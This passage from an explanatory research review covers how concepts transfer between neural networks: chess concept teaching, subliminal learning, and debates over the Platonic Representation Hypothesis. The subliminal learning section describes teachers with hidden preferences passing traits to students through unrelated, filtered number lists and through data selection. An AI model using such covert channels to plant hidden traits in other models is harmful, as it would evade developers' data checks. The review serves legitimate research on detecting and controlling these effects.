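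The table gives students' average scores on two mathematics tests and a graduate-level science test. The older lessons were edited reasoning from much larger models.

| Student | No lesson | Older lesson, 1,000 problems | New lesson, 1,000 problems | Older lesson, 17,000 problems | New lesson, 17,000 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion weights | 39.2 | 42.4 | 47.4 | 46.6 | 49.5 |
| 32 billion weights | 53.2 | 65.6 | 71.4 | 71.5 | 73.2 |

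With the new lessons, 1,000 problems raised the larger student's score by 18 points, and another 16,000 added only 2. This may be because the student already had most of the necessary skills and mainly learned when to use them. The teacher and students were all Qwen models, so the results don't show how well the lessons would work for a very different student.

Hewitt and colleagues taught Gemma new words while keeping the rest of the network fixed, so Gemma must already have been able to produce the kind of answer each word was meant to elicit. One word stood for answers that a stronger Gemini model considers more probable. Gemma could learn a word for this concept through training, but putting examples in the prompt generally failed to control it. For the simpler concepts, ten examples in the prompt worked quite well for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but for Gemma they worked much less well than a trained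 word. Whether a concept can be taught therefore depends on the student network and the teaching method as well as on the concept.

### What a stronger test would vary

A stronger version of the chess experiment would keep the concept and its prototypes but change the conditions that might explain the student's success.

| Condition | In the AlphaZero experiment | Stronger version | Explanation it would test |
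|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | The same as the teacher's | A network of a different design | The lesson depends on how the two networks are built |
| Training data | The teacher's own earlier self-play | Human games, or another program's games | The student was already close to learning the concept |
| Number of examples | One set of prototypes for each concept | Sets of increasing size | The student needs enough answers to copy the teacher's general behaviour |
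| Feedback | A probability for every move | Only the best move, or only the result of the game | Small probabilities pass on unrelated information |
| Test | Choosing a move | Also judging whether a position has the concept | The student learned a habit that happens to give the right moves |

One suitable student of another design is the transformer examined in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025), which has 270 million weights and reads a chess position as a line of text. It plays ordinary chess at grandmaster level but struggles at Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting squares. The study used sparse concept vectors to look for human chess concepts in the network, but did not teach it new ones. One could teach such a network an AlphaZero concept using ordinary positions and then test it on Chess960, where memorized patterns are less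 useful. The teacher would have to play Chess960 well for its moves to be a fair standard.

A very different student might also fail for reasons unrelated to the concept. It might lack a simpler idea that the concept builds on, or need more examples than the student that shares the teacher's history. To distinguish these cases, researchers could change one condition at a time and include a lesson on a familiar concept, such as the fork, in which one piece attacks two others at once. If the student can't learn forks from prototypes either, its failure on the new concept is weak evidence about that concept.

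## Traits that pass to a student through unrelated data

A student model can acquire a trait from its teacher even when the training data contains no examples of that trait. Cloud and colleagues described this effect in language models in 2025 and named it subliminal learning. In their best-known experiment, a teacher that has a preference for owls generates lists of numbers, and a student trained on those lists develops the same preference.

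### The number experiment

Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, repeated the experiment with several animals. It works like this:

1. The researchers give a language model a standing instruction to love cats. This is the teacher.
2. They ask it to continue short lists of random numbers, and discard any answer that contains anything else.
3. They train a student on the remaining lists. The student starts as a copy of the same model, without the instruction.
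4. They ask the student many versions of the question "What is your favorite animal?"

When trained on 25,800 lists, the student named cats in 87% of its answers if the training method allowed only very limited changes to its weights, but in 3% if every weight could change. Nief, Fu and colleagues (*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, 2026) had attributed the effect to such restricted methods, of which LoRA is the most common. But Feng and colleagues found that unrestricted students also acquired the preference strongly when trained on 500,000 lists. A student may therefore fail to acquire a trait because of how it was trained.

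The lists look random to a reader. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) tested whether software could work out the teacher's instruction from them. An outside model, GPT-5.4-mini, saw some of the lists, proposed instructions, and received a score for how well each instruction predicted the data. It named the right animal in none of 20 attempts. A search using the model that wrote the lists succeeded in 18 of 20. The lists therefore contain information about the animal, but it is much easier to recover with the original model.

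Abilities can also pass this way. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to count letters, then trained a student on the teacher's answers to unrelated instructions. The student's counting accuracy rose from 27.3% to 59.8%, compared with 95.2% for the teacher. The student could already count letters to some extent, so the training may have strengthened an existing ability rather than taught a new one.

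### Why a shared starting point helps

A small image network shows the effect more simply. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, used a network with ten outputs for the digits 0 to 9 and three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learned to recognize handwritten digits. The student started with the same initial weights as the teacher and was trained only to match the teacher's extra outputs on images of random noise. Although its training included no images of digits, the student classified 55% of digits correctly on average, compared with about 10% for guessing.

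Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain this, and Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, restate its core. Let Δ be the change in the teacher's weights during its own training. Let J be a table of how much each output that the student copies would change if each weight changed slightly. The student's first small step is then proportional to J<sup>T</sup>JΔ. Multiplying this step by the teacher's change, weight by weight, and adding up the results gives

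Δ · (J<sup>T</sup>JΔ) = |JΔ|² ≥ 0.

A square can't be negative, so the student's first step never moves it opposite to the teacher's change. If that change affects the copied outputs at all, the step goes partly in the same direction.

Suppose the teacher and student start with the same two weights, and training changes the teacher's by (3, 4). The student is trained to copy one output, which rises by 1 for each unit of the first weight and doesn't depend on the second. The teacher's output has therefore risen by 3, and the student's first step is in the direction (3, 0). The dot product of this direction and the teacher's change is 3×3 + 4×0 = 9, which is positive, so the student has started to follow the teacher, though only in the first weight. With a different initialization, the student's output might depend on its weights differently, and matching the teacher's output needn't reproduce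 any of the teacher's change.

The theorem covers only one small step, so Kitkana and Arora measured what happens over a whole training run. The student's updates pointed towards better digit recognition at 78% of steps, but only slightly, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0075 to the direction of fastest improvement. When the researchers removed this component from the updates, accuracy fell to 10%, although the student matched the extra outputs just as well. How closely a student matches those outputs therefore doesn't determine what else it learns.

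A student that shares its teacher's initialization doesn't always pick up the teacher's traits. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) shows that having fewer extra outputs limits how much can pass through them. Zhang and Chen trained teachers to recognize digits and clothing but to confuse trousers with sandals. They then trained students to copy only the teachers' digit outputs on pictures of digits. Small, simple students made the clothing mistake 41% as often as their teachers, and convolutional students hardly made it at all.

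### How numbers can carry a preference

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that the student learns a concept vector. They found the teacher's vector by comparing the teacher's activations with and without the instruction to love cats. When they removed this vector from the activations while the teacher wrote its numbers, students acquired almost none of the preference. In ordinary students, training shifted the activations in a direction close to the teacher's vector, and undoing the shift along that direction removed more than half of the effect.

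In this account, the cat vector makes the model favour cats and also slightly changes which numbers it writes, for reasons specific to that model. A student built on the same model can imitate the numbers by learning the vector, which also makes the student favour cats. A cat vector in another model would affect the numbers differently. Consistent with this, steering a model with its own vector for a trait made it better at predicting text from a copy of itself with that trait. But when Blank and colleagues steered the language model OLMo in this way, it became worse at predicting numbers written by another model, Qwen.

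Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, also argue that the link between animals and numbers has no meaning. If it had meaning, a cat-loving model might, for example, write more nines because cats have nine lives, and any model that knew the saying could pick up the hint. If the link is instead an accident of the model's weights, adding random noise to the weights should create more such accidents. When they added noise to a model and used the noisy version as both teacher and student, the effect became 1.9 times as strong in Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Llama.

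They conclude that teacher and student need the same initialization, because only then would the two models share the same accidental links. The noise experiment supports the idea that meaningless links can pass on a trait. But its teachers and students were always copies of one model, so it couldn't test whether other links work between different models.

### Whether the starting point has to be shared

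Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested this directly with small language models that hadn't been trained to follow instructions. Most were versions of Pythia with 160 million weights. The researchers varied the initialization, the order of the training text and other properties, and tried many training settings for each teacher-student pair. Control students trained on numbers from teachers with no added preference.

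The middle column below gives the share of students that favoured the teacher's animal more than every control did. The last column gives the median rise, in percentage points, in the animal's probability among those students.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initialization, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
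| Different initialization, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different initialization and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes of Pythia | 18% | 1.9 |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

In every row, more students beat the controls than expected by chance. Tang and colleagues also trained OLMo models on different collections of text, and the effect persisted among these models when both the initialization and the collection differed. So none of these shared properties is strictly necessary.

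The results contradict Hadley and Gultepe's claim that transfer requires a shared initialization. They are consistent with the theorem, which gives a condition under which transfer should occur but doesn't rule it out under other conditions. They are also consistent with earlier findings that the effect is usually much weaker between different models. In the Pythia experiments, the strongest transfer between different models often came after long training that also damaged the student's general language ability.

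Feng and colleagues found a similar gap in larger models that do follow instructions. They trained a Llama student and a Qwen student on the same million lists from a Qwen teacher with a preference for cats. The Llama student named cats in none of 1,000 answers before training and in a few percent afterward. The Qwen student named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers after training.

Some of the disagreement may come from differences in what carries the trait. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random draws that matched only how often it chose each number at the start of a list. Between copies of the same model, these lists kept 40% to 92% of the effect in Pythia but only 5% to 36% in OLMo. Earlier researchers had found that shuffling a teacher's numbers across its answers removed most of the effect in larger models trained to follow instructions. A different model might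 pick up a preference for certain numbers more easily than a pattern in their order, though Tang and colleagues' experiment didn't test that.

Tang and colleagues also trained students on the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word. Preferences passed in 26 of 30 pairings of different models, but the training data included the probabilities of animal names, even though the text mentioned no animals. In a version that used only the teacher's most probable words, removing the animal names eliminated almost all transfer from the 160-million-weight Pythia to a larger one. The transfer there came more from openly animal-related information than from hidden traces in unrelated data.

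### A preference or only its subject

A student that names cats as its favourite animal may have acquired its teacher's preference, or may only have become more likely to mention cats. Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, distinguished these possibilities by using some teachers that loved cats and others that hated them. When asked about an animal they love, students of the cat-loving teachers named a cat in 42% of their answers and students of the cat-hating teachers in 39%, compared with 8% for the original model. The students had mostly acquired their teachers' focus on cats without the attitude towards them.

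The teacher's attitude did matter for other traits. Students named the colour crimson as a favourite in 65% of answers when the teacher loved it and 3% when the teacher hated it. For owls, the figures were 9% and 0%.

The effect also appeared in generated images, although the students had trained only on numbers. Their model, Qwen3-VL, handles both text and pictures, and the image generator Qwen-Image uses it to interpret requests. When the generator used a student whose teacher had a preference for cats, the share of pictures showing cats rose by 8.9 percentage points for the request "My favorite cute creature." Students whose teachers had a preference for a colour or an art style hardly changed the pictures, even though their activations for unrelated photographs had shifted toward the trait.

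Students can also learn a concept related to the teacher's trait. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), Zhao and Zhong report that a teacher whose favourite colour was emerald could increase the student's probability of answering "green" by a larger factor than its probability of answering "emerald". In 678 of 900 cases, at least one other answer gained more than the teacher's own. Each case had 29 alternatives, so some would gain more by chance, but the gains were consistently concentrated among related answers. This suggests that students often learn something broader than the exact trait.

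### Controls for a student test

A student in a concept-teaching experiment could improve partly because of such traces, which a human learner presumably couldn't use. The risk is greatest when the student is closely related to the teacher, as in the chess experiment where Schut and colleagues taught an earlier version of AlphaZero. The lessons in that experiment did contain examples of the concepts, and nobody has shown that traces contributed to the student's improvement, but a good score alone can't rule it out.

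As a control, researchers can give the same lesson to students unrelated to the teacher. If the teacher's relative improves by 30 points and the unrelated students by 3, traces are a plausible explanation. If the unrelated students improve by 25, traces probably account for little of the gain, because they usually pass only weakly between different models. Researchers should test several unrelated students, because Tang and colleagues found that some models acquire traits much less readily than others.

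Another control keeps the same examples but takes the answers from a different source. In chess, another strong program could choose the moves. If the lesson is text, a person or an unrelated model could rewrite it. Hadley and Gultepe cite earlier findings that paraphrasing a teacher's text destroys the hidden signal. If rewriting removes the student's gain, researchers still need to check that the new lesson expresses the concept, since a poor rewrite could remove the concept too.

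Writing new answers for the examples doesn't remove traces that the teacher left by choosing them. Feng and colleagues studied a method in which a model with a hidden preference only helps to select items from an existing dataset, and students can still acquire the preference. This matters for unnamed concepts because the prototypes are usually selected using the teacher's own concept vector. A lesson on an unrelated concept is a useful control here too, because the same teacher selects both sets of examples. If both lessons help equally with the original concept, the selection probably passed on something more general about the teacher.

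Researchers should also check whether the examples look informative to people. They could mix prototypes with ordinary examples and ask people to sort them, or show people part of the lesson and ask them to predict the remaining answers. People can still overlook clues, though. In a related experiment, a teacher that favoured Catholicism answered ordinary questions, and the researchers filtered out answers that referred to the religion. Feng and colleagues found that about 1 in 200 of the remaining examples still contained a word such as "grace" or "reverence". When they regenerated the data and filtered it with a different model, students named Catholicism about half as often in one training setting, so some of the influence that had seemed hidden came from readable clues.

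If people can't see anything useful in the examples, they might learn to with practice, just as they might learn to see the faint patterns that image networks use. But a student network's success in learning from the examples gives little reason to expect that people will succeed too.

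## Whether agreement comes from shared data, shared design or the world

When a concept transfers from one network to another, the two networks must have something in common. They may have learned from similar data, or they may share a similar design, which includes their architecture and their objective (the quantity that training is meant to improve, such as the share of correct labels). Or they may both have had to model the same world, in which dogs and stripes exist independently of either network. People are most likely to be able to learn the concept in the last case.

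### What each explanation predicts

Researchers can try to separate the explanations by changing one thing at a time.

| Change | If agreement comes from shared data | If it comes from shared design | If it comes from the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train the networks on different data about the same things | Agreement falls | Little change | Little change |
| Give them different architectures or objectives | Little change | Agreement falls | Little change |
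| Leave them untrained | Agreement disappears | Some agreement remains | Agreement disappears |
| Make them more capable | Agreement rises if they learn more of the same patterns | No clear prediction | Agreement rises |

The effects of shared data, shared design and the world are usually hard to separate in real networks. Most large language models learn from overlapping collections of web text and have the same basic architecture. Data and the world are especially hard to separate, because a photograph of a dog is both training data and evidence about dogs. Comparisons between networks with very different kinds of input are therefore the most informative.

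### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that agreement comes from the world. They propose that as networks improve, their activations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if the networks differ in objective, data and kind of input. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners who see only shadows on a cave wall. Here, photographs and captions are the shadows cast by real events.

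One reason to expect convergence is that each additional task rules out some ways of representing the inputs, so general-purpose networks have fewer options. Another is that larger networks can express more functions, so they are more likely to reach the best solution, while small networks would reach different, imperfect ones.

Huh and colleagues measure agreement between a vision network and a language model by comparing nearest neighbours. For each picture in a captioned set, they find the k pictures closest to it in the vision network and the k captions closest to its caption in the language model. The score is the share of neighbours that the two lists have in common, averaged over all picture-caption pairs. If k is 3, and a beach photograph's neighbours are pictures 4, 7 and 9 while its caption's neighbours are captions 4, 9 and 12, the overlap is 2/3.

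Among 78 vision networks, those that did well on a range of visual tasks had more similar representations than those that did badly. On captioned pictures from Wikipedia, language models that predicted text better had more neighbours in common with vision networks. Shared design or identical data can't easily explain the second result, because the two kinds of network never process the same inputs and usually have different objectives. Still, people took the photographs and wrote the captions, so both reflect what people find worth recording. Huh and colleagues also point out that different senses carry different information (touch can convey an object's shape but not its colour), which may limit how far networks converge.

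*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) favors the more modest reading that networks converge on the statistics of their observations. Those statistics can include accidental correlations, so agreement alone wouldn't show that the networks have recovered the structure of reality.

### How much agreement arises by chance

Even unrelated activations can get high similarity scores. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two causes, both of which raise scores more for large networks.

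The first is width, because the chance level of centered kernel alignment, which compares the similarities between all pairs of inputs, grows with the number of units relative to the number of inputs. The test with Wikipedia captions used 1,024 pairs, and some layers had several thousand units. Neighbour overlap with k neighbours and n inputs has a chance level of k/(n − 1), whatever the width, which is about 0.01 for 10 neighbours and 1,024 inputs.

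Depth also inflates the scores. Researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two networks with 12 layers each give 144 comparisons, and two with 48 layers each give 2,304, so the deeper pair is more likely to get a high score by chance.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both by calibration. They shuffle the captions so that each picture has the wrong one, repeat the whole calculation, including the search for the highest score, and do this many times. They then find a threshold c that unrelated inputs would exceed at most 5% of the time, and convert the real score s into

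calibrated score = max((s − c) / (1 − c), 0).

Suppose a pair of small networks scores 0.60 with a threshold of 0.50, and a pair of larger networks scores 0.70 with a threshold of 0.65. The calibrated scores are 0.10/0.50 = 0.20 for the small networks and 0.05/0.35 = 0.14 for the larger ones, so calibration reverses which pair looks more alike.

Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language networks. The correlation between the score and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for kernel alignment but stayed near 0.85 for neighbour overlap. As the language models became more able, the networks agreed more on which inputs were neighbours, but not on how far apart the neighbours were. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on shared local neighbourhoods. They present it as a refinement of the Platonic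 hypothesis, since networks that agreed on all distances would also agree on neighbours.

If they are right, prototypes that are close together in one network should often be close together in another. The distances between them may still differ, perhaps only because one network's space is stretched unevenly relative to the other's.

### Neighbours, trees and distances

In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), You, Jang and colleagues object that this comparison changes two things at once. Neighbour overlap is local and ignores distances, while kernel alignment is global and depends on them. In September 2026 they added a measure that is global but ignores distances.

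Their measure uses a minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the inputs with the smallest total length. Suppose one network places inputs A, B, C and D along a line at 0, 1, 3 and 7, and another places them at 0, 2, 3 and 10. Both trees consist of the links A–B, B–C and C–D, so the overlap is 3 out of 3, even though the links differ in length.

They then made the test stricter by giving each shared link a weight of

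exp(−|log(D/D′)| / τ),

where D and D′ are the link's lengths in the two networks after rescaling, and τ sets how much mismatch to tolerate. If a link is 20% longer in one network, its weight is 0.83 when τ is 1 and almost zero when τ is 0.01.

After calibration, more capable networks agreed more on both neighbours and tree links. This trend flattened at both scales as τ fell. You and colleagues conclude that networks converge on which inputs are related, locally and globally, and much less on distances. However, two networks with almost the same geometry could still score poorly at the strictest settings, because a mismatch of only 1% reduces a link's weight to 0.37 when τ is 0.01.

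A month later, *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) showed that the tree measure is less global than it seems. A minimum spanning tree always includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. In the example above, those links make up the whole tree. In real pairs of vision and language networks, they made up about 88% of the shared links, so most of the evidence from trees repeats the evidence from neighbours. The remaining links matched more often than chance in nearly all pairs, but Shi and colleagues couldn't establish that these matches increased with model size.

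### How calibration can remove a trend

Shi and colleagues also found that calibration itself can make a trend disappear. The threshold for the highest score across layers depends mainly on the layers with the most chance agreement, which may not be those with the most real agreement. If chance agreement grows faster than the highest score as models get larger, the calibrated score can fall.

They tested this on four families of language models. The table gives the average rank correlation between model size and kernel alignment with vision networks, using the highest score over all layers.

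| Family | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

With a layer chosen in advance, either in the middle or at the end, calibration didn't change the direction of the trend in any family. So the trend may have disappeared in Gröger and colleagues' results partly because they calibrated a highest score, and global convergence remains an open question.

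This doesn't establish global convergence either. The LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA families had only three sizes each, too few for a statistically significant trend. The results also depended on how the researchers prepared the activations. Huh and colleagues' method limits extreme values before scaling every activation to the same length. At the middle layer of BLOOMZ, leaving out the limit on extreme values changed the trend in kernel alignment from 0.70 to −1.00, and the trend in neighbour overlap from 0.84 to −0.92. Even the local trend, which both sides of the dispute accept, can therefore depend on how researchers prepare the activations.

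Measured agreement also depends on the number of test inputs. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) repeats the comparison of images and text with a million pairs instead of 1,024, and finds a much weaker link between a language model's ability and its agreement with vision networks. If k, the number of nearest neighbors compared, stays the same, a larger collection tests finer distinctions. The ten pictures closest to a terrier may be dogs of various breeds in a collection of a thousand but all terriers in a collection of a million, and the captions may not distinguish one terrier from another.

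Shi and colleagues measured this effect on pairs of vision and language networks. As the collection grew from 256 pictures to 16,384, the typical overlap among ten neighbours fell from 0.091 to 0.0085. Chance agreement fell even faster, so the overlap rose from about 2 times the chance level to about 14 times. The overlap stayed roughly constant when the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the collection, and *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) also notes this pattern. So vision and language networks agree well on broad groupings but share few of the finest distinctions. An unnamed concept could easily be one of those fine distinctions.

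### How training and data affect the match

Experiments on simple networks show that a design choice, such as the training method, can determine whether two networks agree. Shi and colleagues trained pairs of linear autoencoders, networks that compress their inputs and then reconstruct them. With plain training, none of the 48 pairs agreed closely enough on neighbours or distances to pass the study's test, however many examples they were trained on. When training also penalized large weights, pairs trained on 4,096 or more examples agreed reliably.

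They also compared two objectives that both teach a network to place related inputs close together. In an idealized model, networks with the two objectives learn the same relations but turn them into different distances. If D is a squared distance in one network, the squared distance in the other is

g(D) = 2(1 − e<sup>−D/(2t)</sup>),

where t is a setting of the objective. With t = 0.5, squared distances of 0.5, 1 and 2 become 0.79, 1.26 and 1.73. The order stays the same, so the neighbours do too, but the largest is now only about twice the smallest instead of four times.

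Shi and colleagues found little sign of such a bend between real vision and language networks, though it would explain why networks agree on neighbours but not on distances. The bend explained only about 0.1% of the mismatch, or less, beyond what a simple rescaling and shift explained, so those networks differ in some less regular way.

Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) offer a different explanation in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*. They treat each activation as a sum of directions, one for each attribute of the input, plus noise. An input has the same attributes in every network, but the directions and weights of those attributes vary between networks. Two inputs that share many attributes will therefore be close in every good network. The similarity of inputs that share few attributes depends more on the particular network, so the overall geometry can differ.

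In this model, more data increases agreement by reducing noise. Bangachev and colleagues compared language models with networks that represent whole texts, and found that the two kinds agreed more about common English words than about rare ones. The results fit noise that is inversely proportional to the square root of a word's frequency, so a word 100 times as common would have a tenth of the noise. Two networks might therefore seem to disagree about a rare concept that both have, because neither has learned it precisely.

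### Networks that have learned nothing

Comparing untrained networks tests the effect of shared design directly, because they have learned nothing from data or the world. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) gave 800 reasoning problems to 14 language models and to untrained versions of them. The untrained versions resembled one another more than the trained ones did. In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, Cárdenas Piepereit (2026) made the same comparison for one pair, Qwen2 and FLAN-T5, but two measures gave conflicting results.

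| Networks | Measure | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 language models (Usama and Chang) | Kernel alignment | 0.612 | 0.864 |
| 14 language models (Usama and Chang) | Neighbour overlap | 0.435 | 0.592 |
| Qwen2 and FLAN-T5 (Cárdenas Piepereit) | Kernel alignment | 0.013–0.015 | 0.81–0.82 |
| Qwen2 and FLAN-T5 (Cárdenas Piepereit) | Neighbour overlap | 0.18–0.30 | 0.05–0.06 |

Cárdenas Piepereit suspects that a few very large numbers in the trained networks' activations distort kernel alignment, and relies on neighbour overlap instead. Such distortion can't explain Usama and Chang's results, because neighbour overlap as well as kernel alignment was higher for the untrained networks. Chance can't explain their neighbour overlap either, because with 5 neighbours and 800 problems the chance level is below 0.01. One possible reason is that the problems came from four collections with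 different formats. Even a random network passes on some information about an input's length and wording, which might be enough for untrained networks to arrange the problems in similar ways.

Usama and Chang conclude that much of the similarity comes from architecture and that learning makes networks less alike. But trained networks may resemble each other for different reasons than untrained ones do, so subtracting one similarity score from the other doesn't measure how much agreement was learned. Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, provide evidence of this in image networks. Their untrained networks mostly shared coarse patterns of light and dark, whereas the structure their trained networks shared grouped pictures by subject, such as food or sports. That structure correlated with the meaning of the pictures' captions at 0.37, compared with 0.05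 for the untrained networks.

Usama and Chang report two other results that are hard to reconcile with the Platonic hypothesis. The trained language models were more alike on problems most of them failed (0.897) than on problems most of them solved (0.830), though the reverse was true for mathematics. They were also much more alike in the layers before a probe could predict whether the answer would be right (0.875) than in the layers after that point (0.274). This suggests that the models share ways of reading a question more than ways of answering it. They could still share a representation of the world, since a model can represent a question accurately and fail to answer it.

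### Related words and synonyms

Cárdenas Piepereit also tested whether language models arrange words by meaning or by which words tend to occur together. The test measured whether the words in 12 pairs of related words and 12 pairs of synonyms were closer together than the words in random pairs within each of four models. For example, "doctor" and "hospital" are related words, and "doctor" and "physician" are synonyms.

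Related words were significantly closer than chance at all five layers tested in Qwen2 and Mistral, and at the first and last layers in FLAN-T5. In Phi-3 they narrowly missed significance at most layers. Synonyms were significantly closer at every layer only in Mistral, although they also reached significance at the last layer of Qwen2 and FLAN-T5. If the models organized words by what they refer to, the effect should have been easier to detect for synonyms. The pattern fits shared data better, because related words often appear in the same texts. However, with only 12 pairs of each kind, the test may have missed weaker effects.

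The main experiment used a small trained network to translate one model's whole activation for a question into another model's space. A translation succeeded if the nearest of 20 candidate activations belonged to the same question, which would happen 5% of the time by chance. Translations between Qwen2, Phi-3 and Mistral succeeded 45% to 50% of the time, but those from Qwen2 to FLAN-T5 succeeded only 5% of the time. FLAN-T5 processes text in both directions, whereas in the other models each word can draw only on earlier words. This suggests that architecture matters, but FLAN-T5 also had a different training objective and different training data, and it was the only model of its kind in the test.

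Cárdenas Piepereit then inserted the translated activations into the second model while it generated text. For one of three pairs, Qwen2 to Phi-3, the text matched the right question in 23% of trials, compared with none when the activation came from the wrong question. The other two transfers, both into Mistral, did not work. Even the successful transfers carried only a loose theme. For example, an activation for a question about how many wheels a bicycle has led Phi-3 to write about how many legs animals have.

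### Varying one factor across many vision networks

Mahner, Roth and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models*, study individual components instead of giving each pair of networks one score. They ran 22,248 photographs of objects through 162 vision networks. For each network, they scored the similarity of every pair of photographs from 0 to 1 and put the scores in a matrix S. They then looked for a smaller matrix W, with no negative numbers, that comes closest to satisfying

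S = WW<sup>T</sup>.

W has a row for each photograph and 50 columns, which Mahner and colleagues call dimensions. Suppose a photograph of a strawberry scores 0.8 on a food dimension and 0.5 on a red dimension, while a photograph of a fire engine scores 0 and 0.9. Their similarity is 0.8×0 + 0.5×0.9 = 0.45. The 162 networks gave 8,100 dimensions in all.

The team matched each network's 50 dimensions one to one with those of every other network to find which dimensions are universal. They measured how closely each matched pair agreed across the photographs, corrected for chance by shuffling, and averaged the results. The scores ranged from almost 0 to 0.54. Repeating the analysis on the same network typically gives about 0.84, so even the most universal dimensions recur only partly in other networks.

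People then judged whether each of 1,059 representative dimensions reflected meaning, appearance, both or neither. They chose "neither" for 78% of the least universal dimensions and 4% of the most universal. They judged 80% of the most universal dimensions to reflect meaning, alone or together with appearance.

The team next compared networks that differed mainly in one respect, using each network's average universality.

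| Factor | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 64 networks of four types, all trained to classify the same photographs | No significant effect |
| Objective | 25 networks with the same architecture and data but different visual tasks | A large effect, with the highest scores for recognizing objects and scenes |
| Objective | 10 networks that learned from unlabeled photographs in different ways | No significant effect after correcting for the number of tests |
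| Data | 6 networks trained on ImageNet and 6 on a larger version of it | No effect found |
| Data | 7 networks trained on different sets of captioned web images | Less variation than among 7 random networks |
| Size | All 162 networks | No significant correlation (0.08) |
| Accuracy | 101 networks tested on ImageNet | No significant correlation (−0.04) |

Mahner and colleagues conclude that no single factor explains universality. The lack of correlation with size and accuracy is also hard to reconcile with the idea that networks converge as they improve.

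These comparisons test whether one type of network has more universal dimensions on average, but not whether networks of the same type share more dimensions with one another than with networks of another type. Suppose half of the networks have one architecture and half have another, and dimensions recur only within each half. Both architectures would then have the same average universality, even though architecture determines which dimensions recur.

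The data comparisons also covered only fairly small differences, since each involved similar kinds of images. The networks trained on different visual tasks give some indication of what a larger change might do. They learned from a separate image collection, and groups of them averaged only 0.05 to 0.12, compared with a median of 0.22 for all 162 networks. Mahner and colleagues attribute the low averages to the narrow tasks, but the unusual data may have contributed.

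### Universal dimensions and the brain

If universal dimensions come from the world, brains should have them too. Chen and Bonner tested this with brain scans of eight people who had looked at 872 photographs. They broke each network's activations into components and measured how well the other networks' activations could predict each component. They then measured how well activity in people's visual cortex could predict the same components.

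Most components were specific to one network, and the scans predicted them poorly. The components that other networks predicted best were also the most brain-like. The correlation between the two measures was 0.61 among networks that differed only in initialization, 0.65 among different architectures and 0.68 among different tasks. Part of this correlation arises because components that vary a lot tend to score higher on both measures. When Chen and Bonner controlled for how much each component varied relative to the others in its layer, the correlations fell to between 0.29 and 0.40. Reducing each network to its 5 or 10 most universal components hardly changed its overall similarity to the brain, raising it slightly on average.

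Untrained networks also shared components, but these were much less brain-like than the ones trained networks shared. The resemblance to the brain therefore can't come only from passing photographs through similar architectures.

Mahner and colleagues found the same connection with different methods. Networks with more universal dimensions better predicted the activity of a visual area in macaques (a correlation of 0.74) and people's choices of the odd one out among three objects (0.76). When they split each network's dimensions in half, the more universal half predicted 42% of people's choices and the other half predicted 37%, compared with 33% for guessing. The difference is clear, but neither half comes close to reproducing human judgments.

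A dimension can be universal without having anything to do with brains. Chen and Bonner point out that if researchers trained a set of networks to count red pixels, the count would be universal within that set. Universality depends on which networks researchers compare and which images they use. Networks that agree on ordinary photographs may respond very differently to each other's metamers.

### Evidence that data or objective matters more

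Other work finds that training makes a large difference. Mahner and colleagues cite earlier studies in which training data and objective often affected how well a network matched brains and behaviour more than architecture did. Usama and Chang cite research identifying overlap in datasets and tasks as a cause of similarity between networks. Bangachev and colleagues cite evidence that similar objectives make networks more alike.

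These findings can be compatible with universal dimensions if most networks learn a small common core, while data and objective determine how well they learn it and what else they learn. Chen and Bonner acknowledge that their networks' universal dimensions could depend on a "shared visual diet". In a preliminary check, they compared networks that had the same architecture and objective but had learned from different images, including faces, places and single objects. The networks still strongly shared some components, and those were again the most brain-like. This supports the view that agreement comes from the world, or at least from what photographs in general have in common.

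*Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) holds the world constant by studying networks that learn to predict the same environment. It reports evidence that their internal representations converge, within limits set by architecture. Similarly, AlphaZero trained on no human games, yet the rules of chess seem to have led it to many human concepts. But chess is a small, closed world with the same rules for every player.

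### Concepts that may be foreign to people

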